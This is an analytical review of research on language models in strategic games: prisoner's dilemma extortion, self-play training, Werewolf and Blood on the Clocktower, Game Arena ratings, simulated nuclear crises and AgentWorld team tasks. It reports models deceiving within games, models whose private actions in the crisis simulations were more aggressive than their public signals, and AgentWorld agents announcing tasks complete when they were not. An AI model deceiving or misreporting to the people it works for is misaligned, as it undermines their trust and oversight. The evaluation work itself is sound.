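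Small sequence models that had not been trained on human language played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning model and half against simple programs. Each program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the models which kind of partner they faced.

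One of the two training methods stays close to next-token prediction. A model first learns to predict records of random programs playing each other, including their moves and payoffs. To choose a move, it simulates continuations of the game and estimates the value Q of each action. It then multiplies its predicted probability for each action by exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If it predicts cooperation and defection with equal probability, cooperating is worth 1 more, and β is 1, it cooperates with probability 0.73. The model then learns to predict the games it played this way. Because the simulated continuations include the partner's replies, it can learn that defecting now lowers its later payoffs.

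Models that trained in this mixed company ended up cooperating with each other. The researchers traced how this happened in stages.

First, a model trained only against the random programs learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best response without further weight updates.

Second, the researchers froze this adaptive model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. In one of their examples, with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 7/26 after only it defected, and 1/2 after only its partner defected. It never cooperates after mutual defection. A partner who always cooperates averages 1.9 points a round while the extortioner averages 3.7, but a partner who always defects soon averages only 1. A partner who adapts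 to maximize its own score will therefore cooperate and accept the smaller share.

Third, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate and was adaptive enough to yield when pressured. Cooperation increased within games and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

Two variations support this account. When the researchers told the models at the start who their partner was, the models ended up defecting. These models didn't have to identify their partner during the game, so they didn't adapt in a way that others could exploit. Models that trained only against one other learner also ended up defecting, although this variation removed both the varied partners and the early training on records.

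Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could occur in large language models, which already adapt to their prompts and train on varied tasks. This is reasonable, but a prisoner's dilemma has only two actions and a simple history. In a negotiation, it is much harder for either side to tell when the other is holding out for more or starting to give way.

### A new skill or an unused one?

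Interactive training could teach a model something pretraining did not, or it could make the model use what it already knew. SPIRAL provides good evidence for the second. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
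| Base model after self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 57.6% |

SPIRAL's self-play training tripled the base model's average. But the ordinary released version of the model, without that training, did nearly as well overall and better at negotiation. The base model also did worse than random moves in two games, which is hard to explain by poor strategy alone, so it probably gave many invalid answers. After training only on tic-tac-toe, its win rate in the dice game Pig rose from 0.2% to 97.6%. Tic-tac-toe can't have taught it much about dice, so most of that gain must have come from learning to take a turn properly.

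Better answer formatting can't explain the gains in the hidden-role games, because the fine-tuned model already made almost no invalid moves. But reinforcement learning could only strengthen things the model sometimes did. Before it began, Seers announced what they knew in about a third of their speeches, and villagers voted together in some games. Whether this type of training creates abilities or only changes how often a model uses them is still debated, according to He and colleagues.

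However, GPT-5's playbook raised the win rate on the training games by only 8 points, while the two stages of training raised it by 48. If the model had just needed a reminder, the playbook should have helped more. Whatever the untrained model knew about Werewolves, advice in the prompt wasn't enough to make it apply that knowledge consistently.

The small models that played the prisoner's dilemma are the best evidence that training on interaction can add a new skill. They had not been trained on any human writing about cooperation or extortion, yet they learned to do both through interaction. This shows that interaction can create strategic behaviour, but not that it does so in a model already trained on thousands of accounts of people bargaining and bluffing.

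Researchers could narrow this down by letting the untrained model play each deal a hundred times and checking whether its best attempts match the trained model's ordinary ones. If they do, training mainly made good play more frequent. That would still be very valuable, because players get only one attempt at each vote. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 25% of games before reinforcement learning and in 62% after it.

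## Have stronger general models outgrown the limit?

Most of the failures described so far come from small models or models at least a generation old. Companies have since released much stronger general models, and several researchers have had them play complicated games without first training them to do so. If these models play well, the missing experience may no longer matter, or their developers may already have supplied it.

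### Running a conspiracy

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf. In the game, which Patel (2026) explains in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, an evil team led by a Demon hides among the good players, and the evil players know each other. As in Werewolf, a player dies each night, and each day the players vote on whom to execute. The good team has to execute the Demon before the Demon kills them all. Each player also has a role with a special power.

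Patel ran 386 games, with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. The best player was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its Elo rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92% of the games between them.

In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. One of the Demon's helpers was the Baron, whose power didn't require him to stay alive. He whispered to the Demon to accuse him, calling himself "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron". The Undertaker is a good player who learns the role of anyone the group executes. The Demon made the accusation, the good players executed the helper, and the real Undertaker announced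 that he had been the Baron. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

This plan depended on how the good players would interpret evidence they didn't have yet. Predicting this is much harder than predicting that a partner will play Rock again. The helper also acted on his prediction, which many earlier models failed to do.

The good players' reasoning was weaker. A correct accusation shows that the accuser wasn't guessing, but a Demon also knows who is evil. Suppose an honest Investigator's accusation is right half the time. Then a correct accusation is evidence of honesty only if Demons who pretend to be the Investigator accuse a teammate less than half the time. Against a team that often sacrifices its own members, the Undertaker's news should have made the good players more suspicious.

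In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution makes the evil team win at once. With his encouragement, the good players had correctly identified the Demon. An evil player who would become the new Demon if the old one died joined the calls to execute the Demon. She added that if the game continued afterwards, the group should execute the Saint next, because he must have been lying. The Saint agreed, since he expected the Demon's death to end the game.

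Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. He also found that models are still limited in long-term strategy and reasoning. Dividing 386 games among many pairs of models also leaves few games per pair. With ten models, for example, each pair would meet about nine times.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, has far more data. When it opened in 2025, an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that language models played games "not very well atm". *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147,015 matches among 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games include chess, poker, bargaining and a team game of word clues. The table gives Elo ratings for some of the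 models. In chess and poker, the lowest-rated model is at zero.

| Model | Overall | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1245 | 412 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 201 | 1343 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 50 | 352 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall and in chess. GPT-6 Astra leads in poker, but the poker data cover only 28 of the models and end on 8 October, while the other data run to 11 November.

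Newer models are generally stronger, but the improvement varies a lot from game to game. By these ratings, GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude Opus 4.6 in practically every game of chess but in only about 62% of poker matches. Luck with the cards narrows the differences in poker, even over matches of 100 hands, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and last in poker, while Opus 4.6 is second to last in chess and twelfth in poker. A model can also improve in general without getting better at a particular kind of play. Anthropic's next two versions of Opus, 4.7 and 4.8, are rated 53 and 41 points below 4.6 in poker.

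Werewolf isn't among the ten games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives separate Werewolf standings from 22 January 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second. Kelly credits both models with noticing when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims. The standings predate most of the models in the table.

The overall rating is also a doubtful measure of bargaining, because it counts every match as a win, a draw or a loss. Presumably, a player who gets 7 points from a deal that gives the other player 9 has lost, while two players who fail to reach a deal and get nothing have drawn. If so, the rating rewards outscoring the partner, and a negotiator who only wants a high payoff should sometimes accept a deal that counts as a loss.

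### How far from the best play?

All the opponents in these rankings are language models. An Elo rating depends only on differences between players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any of these predictions, so two models could be 430 points apart and both lose every game to a competent human.

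To measure how far models are from good play, researchers need a standard outside the group. In the Game Arena version of Connect Four, the player who moves first can always force a win, so researchers could count how often a model moving first gives up that forced win. Plomecka and colleagues note that specialised programs already play the same two-player form of poker at a superhuman level. In chess, a model could play against Stockfish, a program that Kelly says examines millions of positions per second.

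*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses an outside standard of this kind for the strategy game StarCraft. Each model has an hour to write a program that plays the game, and can use practice matches to improve it. Final scores run from 0 for the weakest demonstration program to 100 for the best program written by people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are effectively tied for first among the models. But the program makes all the moves, so this is a test of delegation, like the experiments in which a model wrote the rules and a search algorithm played the game.

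A model could score well against strong programs and still have the weakness against adaptive opponents that Mohri and colleagues describe. To test for it, researchers would need to give an opponent many games to look for the model's mistakes and exploit them.

### Reading an opponent in a nuclear crisis

Rankings also don't show what a model believed about its opponents. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded those beliefs in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each crisis, two models led rival states. Every turn, both assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them.

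In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Since the models faced different opponents, this isn't a fair ranking of their skill. The errors are also hard to judge without a baseline, because predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action might do as well. The models often described each other accurately in writing. For example, they called Gemini erratic, and it did switch between restraint and extreme aggression.

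Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once the conflict reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that Claude's rivals were "usually one step behind in catching on".

Deadlines led to much worse mistakes. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's 18 turns of restraint and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. The simulation, which sometimes makes actions more extreme at random, turned this into all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", then forecast only a nuclear threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of its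 four games without a deadline and six of eight with one.

Eighteen turns of restraint don't show how a player behaves when it is about to lose for good. To predict the attack, Gemini had to reason from GPT-5.2's incentives, since a player facing certain defeat has little to lose by escalating. The untested run of Papers in rock-paper-scissors poses a similar problem, because the record doesn't include the situation the player has to predict.

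GPT-5.2 may have exploited its reputation for restraint, as Payne says, but a player who was simply cautious until defeat was near would leave the same record. Payne also describes the models' reasoning about their rivals as unprompted, which is misleading because the procedure required them to assess and forecast the opponent on every turn. The prompt that got GPT-4 to alternate in Battle of the Sexes also required a forecast first. The simulation therefore shows that these models can reason about an opponent when asked, but not that they would do so otherwise.

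Asking a model to think harder doesn't reliably help either. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a hider-and-seeker game against opponents that reasoned about the other player to different depths. More reasoning effort did not consistently help seekers facing an opponent that took account of how others learn. The comparison combined older and newer test runs, so it is weak evidence about any single model.

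### Long tasks with teammates

In a long cooperative task, players have to keep track of what several partners know and have already done. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online role-playing game, using 100 tasks written by people. Teams of 3 to 20 agents had 25 to 55 rounds, depending on the task. All the agents on a team ran on the same model, but each saw only its own surroundings and could coordinate only through chat. In one of the simplest tasks, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard uses five sticks and a bead to make a magic staff.

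Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. All four failed on 27 of the tasks. The researchers found 61 communication errors in Gemini's messages, 23 of which were out-of-date or redundant messages. In one case, an agent asked whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had already finished the staff. In ten others, an agent confused the team's roles or asked the wrong teammate for materials. In seven messages, an agent announced that the task was complete when it wasn't.

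Sending more messages didn't guarantee success. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 per task and Gemini only 11. But Gemini did much worse without any messages:

| Gemini 3 Flash set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No messages, with a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No messages and no shared plan | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team with one coordinator who sees all messages | 60.0% |

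Shu and colleagues conclude that a plan is of little use to agents who can't revise it together. That is plausible, but the difference between the first two rows is very small. The three lowest percentages can't come from 100 tasks, and 22.9% and 28.6% match whole numbers out of 35, the size of a subset used in the researchers' other tests. If they used that subset here, the shared plan reduced the number of completed tasks by only about two. The ordinary team completed 54.3% of the subset, so if the coordinator was tested on it too, it increased the number by only about two. Even with the coordinator, the team failed 40% of its tasks, so much of the difficulty must lie in the tasks themselves. The single agent was also at a disadvantage because it could take only one action per round, while a team of ten could take ten.

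The researchers report that less than a third of all actions contributed to success, even for Gemini. This figure makes the teams look more wasteful than they were, because the measure scores every failed task as zero. In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

These results don't show that the strongest models would fail. In the overall Game Arena ratings, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash has 178 points and GPT-5 mini has 87, compared with 424 for Gemini 4 Carbon. In both this test and Clocktower, every team consisted of copies of one model, so neither shows how well a model works with unfamiliar partners.

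### Which training deserves the credit?

Even perfect play by a released model wouldn't show that static text is enough to teach a model to play that well. GPT-6 Astra and competing models were also trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and their developers disclose little about what that training included. A model's chess might improve because of better pretraining, because training on mathematics taught it to check consequences, or because it practised chess. The Clocktower schemes are just as hard to attribute. A model may have read about sacrificing a teammate in guides to such games, but it may also have learned to coordinate by training with other agents.

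In chess, most of the improvement seems to come from changes in the models' weights rather than from longer reasoning before each move. In the Game Arena data, Claude Opus 5.5 has a chess rating 926 points above that of Opus 4.6, while using about a quarter as many tokens per turn. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 uses almost nine times as many tokens as Claude Fable 5.2, yet its rating is 384 points lower. Both pretraining and post-training change the weights, so the ratings don't show how much each contributed.

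There is little evidence on whether reasoning training carries over to playing with other agents, and it is mixed. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that Riemer and colleagues tested learned to beat a partner that repeated one move, but did badly against most partners that reacted to its moves. The Microsoft AI chart of training problems included no games against opponents. But a developer that sells teams of agents has an obvious reason to train them together, and that training might help them play Clocktower even if it doesn't include the game.

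The causes of the models' failures are equally hard to identify. GPT-5.2's restraint in crises without a deadline could come from post-training that discourages violence. AgentWorld's teams also used post-trained models, so their outdated messages can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

He and colleagues could measure what each stage contributed because they controlled the training and tested the model after every stage. Testing only the finished models can be misleading. *GameSmith* (2026) compares two small models that first learned from a stronger model's output and then trained by self-play. One trained on newly generated games, and the other on the three games from SPIRAL. After self-play, they won 42.5% and 33.5% of their series against an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Those scores alone might suggest that self-play produced the first model's lead, but it came from imitation,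 since the two models had already scored 39.7% and 26.7% before any self-play.
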